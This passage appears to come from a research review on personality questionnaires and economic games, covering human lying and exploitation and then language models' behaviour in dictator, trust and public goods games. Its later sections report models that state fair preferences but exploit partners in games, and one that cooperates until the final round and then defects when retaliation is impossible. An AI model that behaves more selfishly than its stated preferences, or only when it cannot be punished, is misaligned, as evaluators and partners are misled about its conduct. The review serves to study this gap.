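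If a trait raises cooperation under threat and lowers it otherwise, its effect can be hard to detect when results are averaged across both conditions. The invented figures below show how many of 100 units people might give away.

| | No punishment | Punishment possible | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low scorers | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| High scorers | 5 | 45 | 25 |

Here the questionnaire score predicts giving in each condition, but in opposite directions, so a researcher who averaged the two conditions would find no relationship. The score predicts the change between conditions very well. High scorers give 40 more under threat, and low scorers only 10 more. To detect strategic selfishness, a researcher has to run the game both with and without the threat and correlate the score with the difference in giving.

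### Offers that the other player can refuse

Unlike dictators, proposers in the ultimatum game also face a threat, because the responder can reject their offer. If high scorers respond to threats, their scores should predict stinginess in the dictator game much better than they predict offers in the ultimatum game.

Thielmann and colleagues' pooled results fit this. Machiavellianism correlated at −0.20 with giving in the dictator game but only −0.04 with offers in the ultimatum game. The ultimatum figure comes from six samples, and the two figures come mostly from different people, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one within a single experiment. But the correlation also shrinks for Honesty-Humility, on which there is more data, from 0.26 in the dictator game to 0.09 for ultimatum proposers. Honesty-Humility is a trait in the six-trait HEXACO model of personality, and it means dealing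 fairly with people even when one could exploit them without retaliation.

Responders can't exploit anyone, but their decisions can still be strategic. Meyer reported in 1992 that people who scored high on Machiavellianism tended to accept unfair offers in a single game and resist them in repeated play. Both choices make sense for someone who wants money, because rejecting an offer can increase earnings only in later rounds. Over five rounds, accepting 2 out of 10 each time earns a total of 10, while rejecting the first offer earns 16 if it persuades the proposer to offer 4 in each remaining round.

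Later studies, however, give little support for a general link. Across eight samples, the correlation between Machiavellianism and responders' choices was −0.02. Meyer's one-shot result may not generalize, or the results of studies with different designs may cancel out, as in the punishment example.

Some dictator games come closer to exploitation by letting the player take money that belongs to someone else. In *Maladaptive personality traits as predictors of prosocial and trusting behavior*, Hepp, Mohr and Niedtfeld (2022) gave each of 445 people €2 and told them that another participant had €8 and that they could take as much of it as they liked. One player in ten was actually paid. People higher in antagonism, which includes callousness and a willingness to use others, took more.

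The same experiment tested distrust by having players choose between a fixed sum from the experimenter and an unknown sum that a stranger had supposedly left for them. Suspicious people were not significantly more likely to choose the fixed sum. More than half of the participants came from mental health groups, forums and other sites. The sample therefore probably included more extreme scores than a student sample would, which should have made a link easier to find.

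### Contributing to a group

Thielmann and colleagues' main estimates for public goods games also include the prisoner's dilemma and the commons dilemma, in which people take from a shared resource that runs out if they take too much. In all three games, each person gains by being selfish, but the group loses. Across these games, cooperation correlated at −0.16 with Machiavellianism and 0.18 with Honesty-Humility. *The psychopath's dilemma* reports a similar result for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, in which people who scored higher on a subscale called Machiavellian Egocentricity cooperated less.

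The correlation of −0.16 between Machiavellianism and cooperation may only partly reflect exploitation, since cynical players may cooperate less to protect themselves. A general tendency to trust people correlated with cooperation in these games at 0.15.

The payoffs also affect which questionnaire works best. Researchers measure the conflict between individual and group interests with an index called K:

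K = (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if none do) / (payoff of a lone defector − payoff of a lone cooperator)

The four-player public goods game described earlier has a K of (16 − 10) / (22 − 4), or 0.33, which Thielmann and colleagues class as high conflict because it is below 0.4. Honesty-Humility predicted cooperation better in high-conflict games, where free riding is tempting, while Machiavellianism predicted it better in low-conflict games.

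This may be because many ordinary people also free ride when the temptation is strong, so high scorers don't stand out. When people would give up little by cooperating, those who still refuse may be unusually keen to come out ahead of others. Only four samples measured Machiavellianism in low-conflict games, so this difference needs more evidence.

### Which trait predicts best

The table shows Thielmann and colleagues' pooled correlations with generous or cooperative choices, with the number of samples in brackets. The correlations are already corrected for unreliable measurement.

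| Role or game | Machiavellianism | Honesty-Humility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator | −0.20 (16) | 0.26 (43) |
| Trustee | −0.20 (11) | 0.22 (7) |
| Social dilemmas, including public goods | −0.16 (20) | 0.18 (27) |
| Investor | −0.16 (10) | 0.11 (12) |
| Ultimatum proposer | −0.04 (6) | 0.09 (16) |
| Ultimatum responder | −0.02 (8) | 0.02 (15) |
| **All games** | **−0.16 (43)** | **0.20 (80)** |

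Of the 51 traits, social value orientation had the highest correlation, at 0.26. It describes how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs compared with their own. But researchers usually measure it by asking people to divide hypothetical sums of money, so the measure is closer to a small dictator game than to a personality questionnaire. Guilt-proneness came next at 0.22, although 19 of its 24 samples measured only what trustees returned. Honesty-Humility predicted trustees' returns equally well.

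Honesty-Humility is therefore the best-supported questionnaire measure. Its overall correlation of 0.20 is based on about 16,900 people and a variety of games. The correlation is only slightly stronger than the one for Machiavellianism, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (0.17 to 0.22 for Honesty-Humility and 0.12 to 0.21 for Machiavellianism, ignoring the sign). Any real difference may come from the content of the questionnaires, since Honesty-Humility is by definition about not exploiting people, while much of MACH-IV is about what other people are like.

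Suppose an employer uses an Honesty-Humility questionnaire to avoid people who would keep more than the typical person does. With a correlation of 0.20, and assuming scores on both measures follow bell curves, about 56 of every 100 people with below-average Honesty-Humility would keep more than the typical person, compared with 50 of 100 chosen at random. This difference could be useful for comparing large groups, but the questionnaire is of very little use for predicting what any one person would do.

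The strength of the link also varies between studies. Thielmann and colleagues calculated the range in which the true correlation in a new study would probably fall. For Honesty-Humility, the range was 0.08 to 0.32, so a new study should usually find at least a weak relationship in the expected direction. For Machiavellianism, it was −0.34 to 0.01. The same questionnaire could be fairly informative in one experiment and useless in the next, as one would expect if the result depends on details such as whether the victim can retaliate.

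Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait can affect behaviour only if the game allows it to. Honesty-Humility matters when a player can exploit someone, but hardly at all for an ultimatum responder, who can't. The wider results support this, since the three traits with the largest correlations were all ones that the researchers had linked only to opportunities for exploitation. A smaller analysis of 15 experiments by Kline and colleagues (2019), also called *Personality and prosocial behavior*, found that only two of the Big Five traits, agreeableness and openness, had a clear positive relationship with generous or cooperative play. Thielmann and colleagues found correlations of just 0.12 and 0.07 for these two traits.

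Real money made almost no difference to most correlations, but all three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) predicted selfish choices better when the payoffs were hypothetical. For Machiavellianism, the difference between hypothetical and paid games was about 0.14, nearly as large as its overall correlation of −0.16. Hypothetical choices are themselves close to self-reports, so the overall correlation probably overstates how well Machiavellianism predicts choices that cost people real money.

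### What several games have in common

A weak correlation could also mean that a single game is a poor measure of a broad trait. *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 276 people, mostly students at the University of Miami. Each played six rounds as dictator, six as investor and six as trustee, starting each round with between 30 cents and a dollar. They also rated their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and friends, relatives and partners rated most of them on the same traits.

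Individual games had almost no relationship with the self-ratings that they should have matched:

- Giving as dictator correlated at 0.04 with self-rated altruism.
- Sending as investor correlated at 0.10 with self-rated trust.
- Returning as trustee correlated at 0.02 with self-rated trustworthiness.

Random noise doesn't explain this. Players were very consistent over the six rounds of each game (alphas above 0.9), and the statistical model removed much of the remaining error. Repeating one game gives a precise measure of how someone plays that game, which may have little to do with how they describe themselves in general.

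The correlations were stronger when McAuliffe and colleagues isolated what returning money had in common with the other two decisions. This shared factor correlated at 0.20 with self-rated altruism, 0.21 with trust and 0.14 with trustworthiness, though the last was not statistically significant. Its correlation with other people's ratings of a player's trustworthiness was higher, at 0.33. People who know the player may judge this trait more accurately than the player does, or report it more honestly, which would partly explain why self-report questionnaires can fail to predict behavior.

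Most of these relationships weakened when 200 of the participants came back at least a week later. The correlation with self-rated trust fell from 0.21 to 0.00, while the correlation with other people's ratings of trustworthiness held up better, at 0.24. Players' choices were fairly consistent, correlating at 0.60 to 0.71 between the two sessions, but they gave less as dictators and returned less as trustees the second time. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that people first play by the habits of everyday life, where selfishness can damage their reputation, and then learn that it doesn't in the laboratory. They can't rule out other explanations, and the smaller second sample made weak correlations harder to detect.

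People's behaviour in one game predicts their behaviour in another better than questionnaires do. Thielmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which behaviour in different games correlated at about 0.40, twice the figure for Honesty-Humility. This is partly because the games are similar, usually involving anonymous strangers and small windfalls. But a game may also measure something that questionnaires don't. In *Preliminary results for an economic exchange game*, 169 adults played a game in which they could steal points from another player. The number of points they stole helped to predict their antisocial traits even after controlling for Machiavellianism, agreeableness and concern about harming others.

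## Do questionnaires predict lying in people?

A trustee can keep an investor's money without saying anything false, so the trust game results don't show whether a questionnaire can identify people who lie. Honesty-Humility predicts lying fairly well when a lie earns real money. The results for Machiavellianism are weaker and less consistent.

### How payoffs affect lying

Gneezy's 2005 experiment used the sender-receiver game with three sets of payoffs and 75 pairs of players for each. He also had other people, as dictators, choose between the same two options without sending a message. The table lists the sender's or dictator's amount first in each pair of payoffs.

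| Option A | Option B | Senders who lied to get B | Dictators who chose B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 and $6 | $6 and $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5 and $15 | $6 and $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5 and $15 | $15 and $5 | 52% | 90% |

Between the first and second rows, the sender's gain from a lie stays at $1 while the receiver's loss rises from $1 to $10, and lying falls by half. Between the second and third rows, the loss stays at $10 while the gain rises from $1 to $10, and lying triples. Senders responded both to their own gain and to the receiver's loss.

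In every row, far more people took the selfish option as dictators than lied to get it. Many people will take money from a stranger but won't lie for it, so a questionnaire that predicts exploitation may not predict deception. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia cite a later experiment in which some people refused to lie even when lying would have helped both players.

A sender who expects not to be believed can also mislead the receiver by telling the truth. *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!* (Sutter, 2009) counts this as deception and reports a good deal of it in its experiment. A simple count of false messages would classify these senders as honest.

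This could hide a real link with Machiavellianism, because cynical people may be more likely to expect not to be believed. For example, 100 high scorers might all want B, but 30 of them might expect the receiver to distrust them and so send a true message to mislead. Among 100 low scorers who all expect to be believed, 70 might want B and send a false message, while the other 30 send an honest one. Both groups would send 70 false messages, although all 100 high scorers and only 70 low scorers were trying to mislead the receiver.

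Counting lies also misses evasion. The experiment in *Deceptive Communication* let senders avoid the truth without lying directly. Senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth.

### Coin tosses and die rolls

Most research on personality and paid lying uses a simpler task with no receiver. Participants toss a coin or roll a die in private, knowing that they will earn a bonus if they report a particular result, such as a four on the die. Nobody checks, so anyone can claim to have won. The bonus comes from the experimenter, so lying in this task is closer to cheating an institution than to deceiving a partner.

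The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but can estimate how many people in a group were willing to. If *p* is the chance of really winning and *d* is the share of people who would claim a win whatever happened, then:

share reporting a win = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*

Suppose 68 of 100 people report winning a coin toss. Then *d* is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.36, so about 36 people were willing to lie. The other 32 reported wins came from honest people who won. About half of the 36 also won, so only about 18 of the 68 reported wins were false.

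A reported win is therefore weak evidence that a particular person is willing to lie, which weakens any correlation between reported wins and questionnaire scores. In this example, the correlation would be about half of that between the scores and actual willingness to lie, so a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.10. A researcher would need about 740 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, compared with about 190 if they could observe willingness to lie directly. A die roll with one winning number adds less noise because honest players seldom win. With the same share of people willing to lie, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.16.

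Heck, Thielmann and colleagues note in *Who lies?* (2018) that many earlier analyses ignored this noise and so underestimated the effect of personality. A regression that uses the formula above to estimate how a trait changes *d*, rather than the share of people who report a win, removes this bias. It can't recover the information lost to the noise, so small studies still give very uncertain answers.

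### Machiavellianism and the coin toss

*Manipulating the odds* (Jaffé, Greifeneder and Reinhard, 2019) used this kind of regression in four online studies of Americans, nearly all of them men. Participants completed MACH-IV, then tossed their own coin for a bonus of about 50 pence or 50 cents. The researchers didn't offer an online coin because participants might have suspected that it recorded the result.

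The odds ratios below show how the odds of being willing to lie change when a person's MACH-IV score is one standard deviation higher. A ratio of 1 means no change. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong by chance if none existed.

| Study | Participants | Estimated share willing to lie | Odds ratio for Machiavellianism | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (exploratory) | 164 | 44% | – | 0.003 |
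| 2 | 241 | 32% | 5.37 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 467 | 36% | 1.13 | 0.62 |
| 4 (preregistered) | 516 | 38% | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| 2 to 4 combined | 1,224 | 36% | 1.39 | 0.094 |

Machiavellianism predicted lying in the two smaller studies but not in the two larger ones. In the two smaller studies, participants wrote before the toss about either why or how they would stay healthy. Jaffé and colleagues expected that thinking about "why" would make people think more abstractly, and that their traits would then affect their behaviour more. Because of how they coded the two groups, their odds ratios and *p*-values in the table apply only to the "why" group.

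In Study 1, half the participants were playing for a bonus that would go to UNICEF. The result comes from only one of the four groups, the 42 people who wrote about "why" and could keep the bonus. Their MACH-IV scores correlated at 0.38 with reporting a win. In the other three groups, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.02.

The pattern was similar in Study 2, with correlations of 0.17 in the "why" group and −0.04 in the "how" group. Across all three later studies, the correlations were only 0.06 and 0.01, or about 0.12 and 0.02 after correcting for the luck of the toss.

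The combined odds ratio for the "how" group is about 1.03. Averaging the two groups gives a ratio of about 1.2, meaning that roughly 40 percent of people one standard deviation above the mean would be willing to lie, compared with 32 percent of those one standard deviation below. Jaffé and colleagues found no reliable link, but their data don't rule out a larger effect than this average. The combined result for the "why" group is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of lying to roughly double the odds.

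### Catching individual cheats

Jones and Paulhus (2017), in *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad*, avoided the noise by fixing the outcomes of the coin flips. They told 292 online workers that a software glitch let them flip a virtual coin more than once, and asked them to flip it only once to be fair. The program made everyone lose the first two flips and win the third, so workers could win the bonus only by ignoring the request. Thirteen percent of them flipped again.

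Cheating correlated at 0.18 with SD3 Machiavellianism, 0.21 with narcissism and 0.23 with psychopathy. When the researchers entered all three traits into one regression, none was a statistically significant predictor. The traits overlap, so the study can't show that Machiavellianism in particular leads to cheating.

In a second study of 441 workers, half read the original message and half were warned that the researchers would check for extra flips and reject the work of anyone who had cheated. Rejection damages a worker's record and can exclude them from future jobs. The warning reduced cheating from 17 to 10 percent. The correlation between cheating and Machiavellianism was 0.21 without the warning and 0.05 with it, while the correlation with psychopathy hardly changed (0.17 and 0.15).

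This fits the trust game evidence that some high scorers behave better when others can punish them. But with roughly 220 people in each condition, the true correlation under the warning could be as high as about 0.18. Another of the studies found that Machiavellian people also cheated when the risk was high if they had first done a task meant to wear down their self-control.

Flipping a coin twice breaks a rule but isn't quite lying, so Jones and Paulhus ran another study in which participants had to lie to cheat. Both Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted who cheated.

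### Honesty-Humility and the dark core

The best evidence on any questionnaire comes from Heck and colleagues' reanalysis of 16 studies, with 5,002 responses to paid cheating tasks. They estimated that 26 percent of people were willing to lie. The odds of being willing to lie roughly halved (a ratio of 0.53) with each additional standard deviation of Honesty-Humility. The estimated share willing to lie was 38.1 percent among people one standard deviation below the mean and 14.8 percent among those one standard deviation above. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.27 between the score and willingness to lie.

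Other broad traits predicted lying much less well. People who scored higher on agreeableness in one Big Five questionnaire lied somewhat less, but agreeableness did not improve the prediction once Heck and colleagues accounted for Honesty-Humility. Older people were less likely to lie, and men and women did not differ in how likely they were to lie. Neither age nor sex explained the effect of Honesty-Humility.

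The questionnaire doesn't seem to work only because it includes questions about cheating, such as whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if they could never be caught. The items about modesty predicted lying about as well as those about fraud and theft, with odds ratios of 0.64 and 0.63. The link between questionnaire scores and lying was also no weaker in studies where people did the task at least two weeks after the questionnaire, so a wish to be consistent with recent answers probably doesn't explain it.

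*Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2024) tested the Dark Triad, which Heck and colleagues did not, in a preregistered study of 1,916 people who completed two paid measures of dishonesty about five weeks apart. Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism were all linked to dishonesty, but almost entirely through what they have in common. Psychologists call this the dark core, a general tendency to pursue one's own gain whatever harm it does to others. Only narcissism had an effect beyond that core. The effect was small, and Hilbig and colleagues think it may reflect competitiveness.

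A high Machiavellianism score therefore seems to predict lying somewhat, but a measure of the dark core would predict it about as well. The cynicism and strategic thinking that distinguish Machiavellianism from the other dark traits add little or nothing to the prediction.

The same study found that lie scales did not predict dishonesty. Psychologists include these scales in questionnaires to detect people who are making themselves look good, often by asking about minor faults that nearly everyone has. People who give suspiciously virtuous answers are apparently no more likely than others to lie for money.

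Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, measured people's dishonesty three times, over periods of up to three years, and found notable consistency. Some people are more inclined to lie than others, so a good questionnaire should have something stable to predict. Randomness in lying therefore can't easily explain the weak results for other traits.

Machiavellianism often looks like a stronger predictor in research on students. The review *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty* describes a study in which Machiavellianism had a standardized effect on cheating of 0.65 for men and 0.69 for women. But such studies usually ask students how often they cheat, so they compare one self-report with another. Someone frank enough to endorse manipulation may also be more willing to admit cheating. *Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating* (Barbaranelli, Farnese and colleagues,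 2018) calls earlier findings on Machiavellianism and academic cheating "quite inconclusive". In its sample of more than 200 Italian students, those who scored high on amoral manipulation were more prone to cheat when they thought their classmates did too.

### The sender-receiver game and the SD3

Before training language models on questionnaire answers, Lulla and colleagues gave 318 people the SD3, the six sender-receiver trials described earlier and various other tasks. Because of technical problems, only 277 of them had complete data.

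The researchers used LASSO to predict each Dark Triad score from people's behaviour and their answers to an empathy questionnaire. LASSO fits all the predictors together and reduces the coefficients of the weakest ones to zero. Selfish lies remained as a predictor of narcissism, with a small coefficient of 0.09, but dropped out for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Machiavellianism was more closely related to low empathy and to accepting harm for a greater good in moral dilemmas.

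The coefficient for narcissism was statistically significant, but the result gives little support to the idea that lying reveals narcissism. Lulla and colleagues tested each statistical model by fitting it to some of the participants and predicting the scores of the rest. For narcissism, the average R² was −0.09, so the model did worse than guessing the average score for everyone.

LASSO can drop a predictor that overlaps with others, so Machiavellianism might still have correlated with lying but added nothing to the prediction beyond low empathy. The measure of how readily someone lies is also rough, because only three of the six trials rewarded a lie.

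Participants may also have earned nothing by lying. They received a flat $15 for the whole study, and Lulla and colleagues mention no payment that depended on the messages. If there was none, the game failed Smith's saliency condition, and the choices were closer to statements about what people would do. That should have made a link between questionnaire scores and lying easier to find, since the Dark Triad traits predict selfish choices better when the money is hypothetical.

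### Lying compared with failing to repay trust

Machiavellianism scores probably predict whether someone will lie for money slightly less well than whether they will repay trust. Their pooled correlation with the amount trustees return is −0.20. Their correlation with cheating is about 0.2 in Jones and Paulhus's low-risk conditions and less than 0.1 in the combined coin-toss studies, even after averaging the two groups and correcting for luck.

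MACH-IV may predict lying less well than it predicts what trustees return because much of it is about other people's motives. A low opinion of others may matter more when deciding whether to repay a stranger than when reporting a coin toss. Lying doesn't seem to be harder to predict in general, since Honesty-Humility correlates at about 0.27 with willingness to lie and 0.22 with what trustees return, even though the second figure is corrected for unreliable measurement and the first only for luck. However, the lying and trust results come from different people and different tasks, so the gap could also reflect the samples or how the researchers measured lying.

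## Stated preferences and game choices in models

Unmodified language models tend to share money fairly in simple allocation tasks, but some play public goods games much more selfishly than their allocations imply. An unmodified model has no persona prompt and has not been retrained or steered for the experiment.

### Sharing a pot that the model could keep

Cook and colleagues had ten open models play the dictator game, and most offered close to half of the pot, whatever its size. The main exceptions were Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick; Maverick usually offered little.

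The researchers also estimated how much each model disliked having more than the other player. In their formula, each dollar of advantage counts as a loss of α dollars. Giving away a dollar costs the model $1 and shrinks its advantage by $2, so sharing is worthwhile only if α is above 0.5. Eight of the nine models with an estimate had an α between about 1.5 and 3.7, while Maverick's was about 0.2. Cook and colleagues put the typical human value below 0.5.

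Some of the models that shared money could evidently work out that keeping it paid best. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 percent of the pot when it advised a player, but offered about 44 percent when the prompt told it to play as that player. Llama 4 Scout's figures were almost the same. A model that negotiates for a customer is closer to the adviser than to the player, so its fairness as a player may not carry over to that job.

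A tendency to please the user doesn't fully explain the sharing either. One of the first-person prompts makes the user the recipient, with a pot to be "divided between us". If models shared mainly to please the user, they should have offered the most in the first person, but Mistral Small 3.1 offered only about 16 percent there.

Newer models differ more from one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the pot, compared with a human average of 40 percent. OpenAI's newest models offered less. Scores on a trust index ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

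### What models expect trustees to return

The trustee's decision is better evidence about exploitation than any of these offers. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studied that decision mainly by asking 20 models what they expected trustees to do. Human trustees return 37 percent of the tripled money on average.

The researchers showed a model five past exchanges and asked it to predict what fraction a trustee would return in a new one. They used the prediction to generate five new exchanges, showed those to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Because only five examples carry over each time, the starting examples matter less and the predictions increasingly reflect the model's own expectation. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human data. Grok-4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 expected trustees to return less than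 people do.

A model that expects others to return 37 percent might still keep everything itself. To check this, Yan and colleagues had models play the trustee after seeing one earlier exchange. They compared GPT-4.1's returns with three sets of predictions, each made by starting from a different assumption about trustees and adjusting it for that exchange.

| Starting assumption | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns | Typical error |
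| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1's own expectations | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Human data | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Every return rate equally likely | 0.79 | 0.16 |

The prediction in the last row uses no prior assumptions about trustees. If the earlier trustee returned 6 of 24, the predicted return is (6 + 1) / (24 + 2), or 27 percent, close to the 25 percent in the example. Its correlation is almost as high as the others', so most of the agreement probably comes from GPT-4.1 following the example. Including GPT-4.1's stated expectations makes the predictions slightly more accurate, but this is weak evidence that those expectations reveal how trustworthy the model is.

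### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Two 2025 studies reported that models trained to reason cooperated less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested pairs of related models in a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each player either contributed everything or kept it, and the experimenters doubled the pot. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials, and the average share it gave away as the dictator in a dictator game.

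| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Contributed to the public good | Given away as dictator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The public goods results differ widely between developers. Claude contributed almost every time, with or without reasoning, while DeepSeek V3 mostly kept its money even without reasoning.

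When Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step included ensuring self-interest. Instructions like that could lower contributions even if reasoning in general does not.

In repeated games, o1 earned more than GPT-4o when the two were in the same group, because it kept its money while GPT-4o contributed. This looks like exploitation, although o1 also contributed more over time in these mixed groups. After ten rounds, members of groups made up only of o1 had earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 in groups of GPT-4o.

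*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference between traditional and reasoning models in a public goods game where players could join an institution for sanctioning others. Traditional models hardly ever free-rode, while reasoning models contributed less, joined the institution less often and earned less.

Newer models only partly fit this pattern. In Affonso's data, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent, well below the older GPT-4o Mini at 50.3 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at nearly the same rate with its thinking mode (26.5 percent) as without it (28.5 percent), and Gemini 3 Pro reached 56.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 71.5 percent. Differences between developers explained more of the variation than differences in reasoning ability did. These rates come mainly from repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where a selfish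 player may cooperate to keep the other player cooperating, so they don't directly disprove the one-shot public goods results.

The final round removes that motive, and models with similar overall cooperation rates can differ sharply in it. In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. Gemini's pattern resembles that of the people with high Machiavellianism scores, who shared when the other player could punish them and kept the money otherwise. An evaluator who looked only at the ten-round average would miss this pattern.

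### A direct comparison of preferences and play

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares a model's play with the preferences the same model states when asked, which none of the results above do. It covers three open models of about 30 billion parameters each: Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

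Each model first took 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five new, with 220 menus of options in total. In some menus, the model divides tokens between itself and a recipient who has no decision to make. In others, it chooses between tokens for itself and a benefit to the environment. The tests are more like a long series of small, hypothetical dictator games than a personality questionnaire, because the model never rates a statement about itself. Some of the tests are standard measures of social value orientation in people.

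Abels and colleagues then looked for the preferences that best explained the answers. Their formula gives every outcome a value:

value = *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − *g* × payoff gap + *e* × environmental benefit

The weights *m*, *g* and *e* describe how strongly money, inequality and the environment affect the model's choices, and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism share, *a*, runs from 0 (only the model's own money counts) to 1 (only the partner's does), and at 0.5 the two count equally. The formula assumes that the model is more likely to choose options with higher values, but sometimes chooses a worse one and occasionally chooses at random. When fitting the same formula to games, the researchers also allowed for short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the previous move.

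The games lasted one to five rounds, and the model received 10 tokens each round. Its partner was a script, and the prompt disclosed the script's rule, such as contributing a fixed amount or copying the model's last move. There were three games:

- **Public goods game:** a two-player version in which a contributed token can pay the contributor and the partner different amounts.
- **Collective-risk dilemma:** if the two players together contribute too little, both may lose part of what they kept.
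- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** both players draw on a shared stock, and drawing too much lowers the return and can exhaust it.

Each model played 500 versions of each game with different payoffs and partners, 100 of them ten times.

With no persona prompt, all three models had an altruism share of about 0.5 in the preference tests and close to 0 in every game. In the games, they also put less weight on the environment than they did in the tests. Concern about the payoff gap was near zero in both settings.

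A public goods game shows how much a model's contribution can depend on whether its altruism share is 0.5 or 0. Suppose that only money matters and that each token the model contributes returns 0.6 to it and 0.8 to its partner, so the model loses 0.4 per token. With an altruism share of 0.5, contributing a token is worth (0.8 − 0.4) / 2, or +0.2, to the model, so it contributes all 10. With a share of 0, contributing a token is worth −0.4, so it contributes nothing. If the partner contributes 5 tokens, the generous model ends with 10 and its partner with 16, while the selfish model ends with 14 and its partner with 8.

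Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the tests to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more than predicted. The gap was clearest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the predicted payoffs were fairly balanced but the models took high payoffs and left their partners with low ones. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly. The researchers plot these payoff gaps but don't give an average, so the clearest measure of their size is the drop in the altruism share from about 0.5 to nearly 0.

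Partners did better in the other two games, but that doesn't show that the models were generous. A selfish player may also contribute to avoid a shared loss, or draw less from a common stock because drawing too much lowers its own return. Of the three games, the public goods game best distinguishes a player who values the partner's payoff from one who doesn't.

An evaluator who relied on the preference tests would have expected all three models to treat a partner's money much like their own. The models' altruism scores were about equal, so they did not predict that Muse and Qwen would leave their partners with less than Gemma did. A test that overstates every model's generosity by the same amount could still identify the most selfish one, but three models are too few to show whether preference tests can rank models.

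When persona prompts specified what the models should value, the altruism estimates from the tests and the games rose and fell together in Gemma and Qwen. The tests can apparently detect a large difference in altruism created by prompting, even though they don't accurately predict how a model will play without a persona prompt.

### What else could produce the gap

A model that values its partner's payoff might still keep its tokens for strategic reasons, either because it expects the partner to free-ride or because it plans to contribute later. The design makes both explanations unlikely, because the prompt included the partner's rule and the comparison used only the last round, when the model's choice could not affect later play.

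Reciprocity is harder to rule out. Some of the scripted partners contributed little or nothing, and others punished the model for low contributions. Many people would share with a passive recipient but not with a partner who had contributed nothing. The formula has no term for reciprocity, so fitting it to such choices could make a fair-minded player look selfish. Separating the results by the partner's contribution would help show whether the models were exploiting cooperative partners or refusing to reward uncooperative ones.

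A systematic mistake could explain a shift that favored the model's own payoff in every game, which random mistakes don't easily explain. A preference test lists what each person gets under each option, whereas in a game the model has to work that out from the rules. A model that calculated its own return and overlooked its partner's would look selfish without having chosen to be. Listing every player's final payoff for each possible contribution would test this. If the models then shared as they had in the preference tests, miscalculation would be a likely cause of the shift.

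The amount of reasoning might also differ between the preference tests and the games. Abels and colleagues ran the preference tests at low reasoning effort and do not state the setting for the games. If the models reasoned more in the games, the drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado found could explain part of the gap.

The models may also have treated the two tasks differently. A request to divide tokens with a passive recipient looks like a question about fairness. A game with a partner who follows a published rule may look like a problem to solve, with no one on the other side who could benefit. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, so the gap could be larger or smaller with another.

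Models sometimes play differently depending on who they are told their partner is. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models in a 20-round public goods game that they were playing either another AI agent or a copy of themselves. When both players had instructions to prioritize the common good, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 fewer points out of 10 if it was told that its partner was also GPT-4o. The difference shrank to about 0.5 with reworded prompts, no repeated reminders of the rules and no request for reasoning. When both players had neutral instructions, the difference was no more than about 0.5 for any of the four models. This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the partner's identity explains a gap as large as the one Abels and colleagues found in models without special instructions.

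### Beliefs about a character and the character's choices

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of consistency in older Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models. They asked each model how characteristics such as age or openness would affect trust, then had it play the investor as 50 characters who differed in those characteristics. A model was consistent if, for example, it predicted that older people send more and its older characters did send more.

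They asked for the predictions in three ways. The table shows the median rank correlation between the predicted order and the order in the simulated games, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General trust, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| General trust, with the game's rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
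| Dollars sent in the game | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

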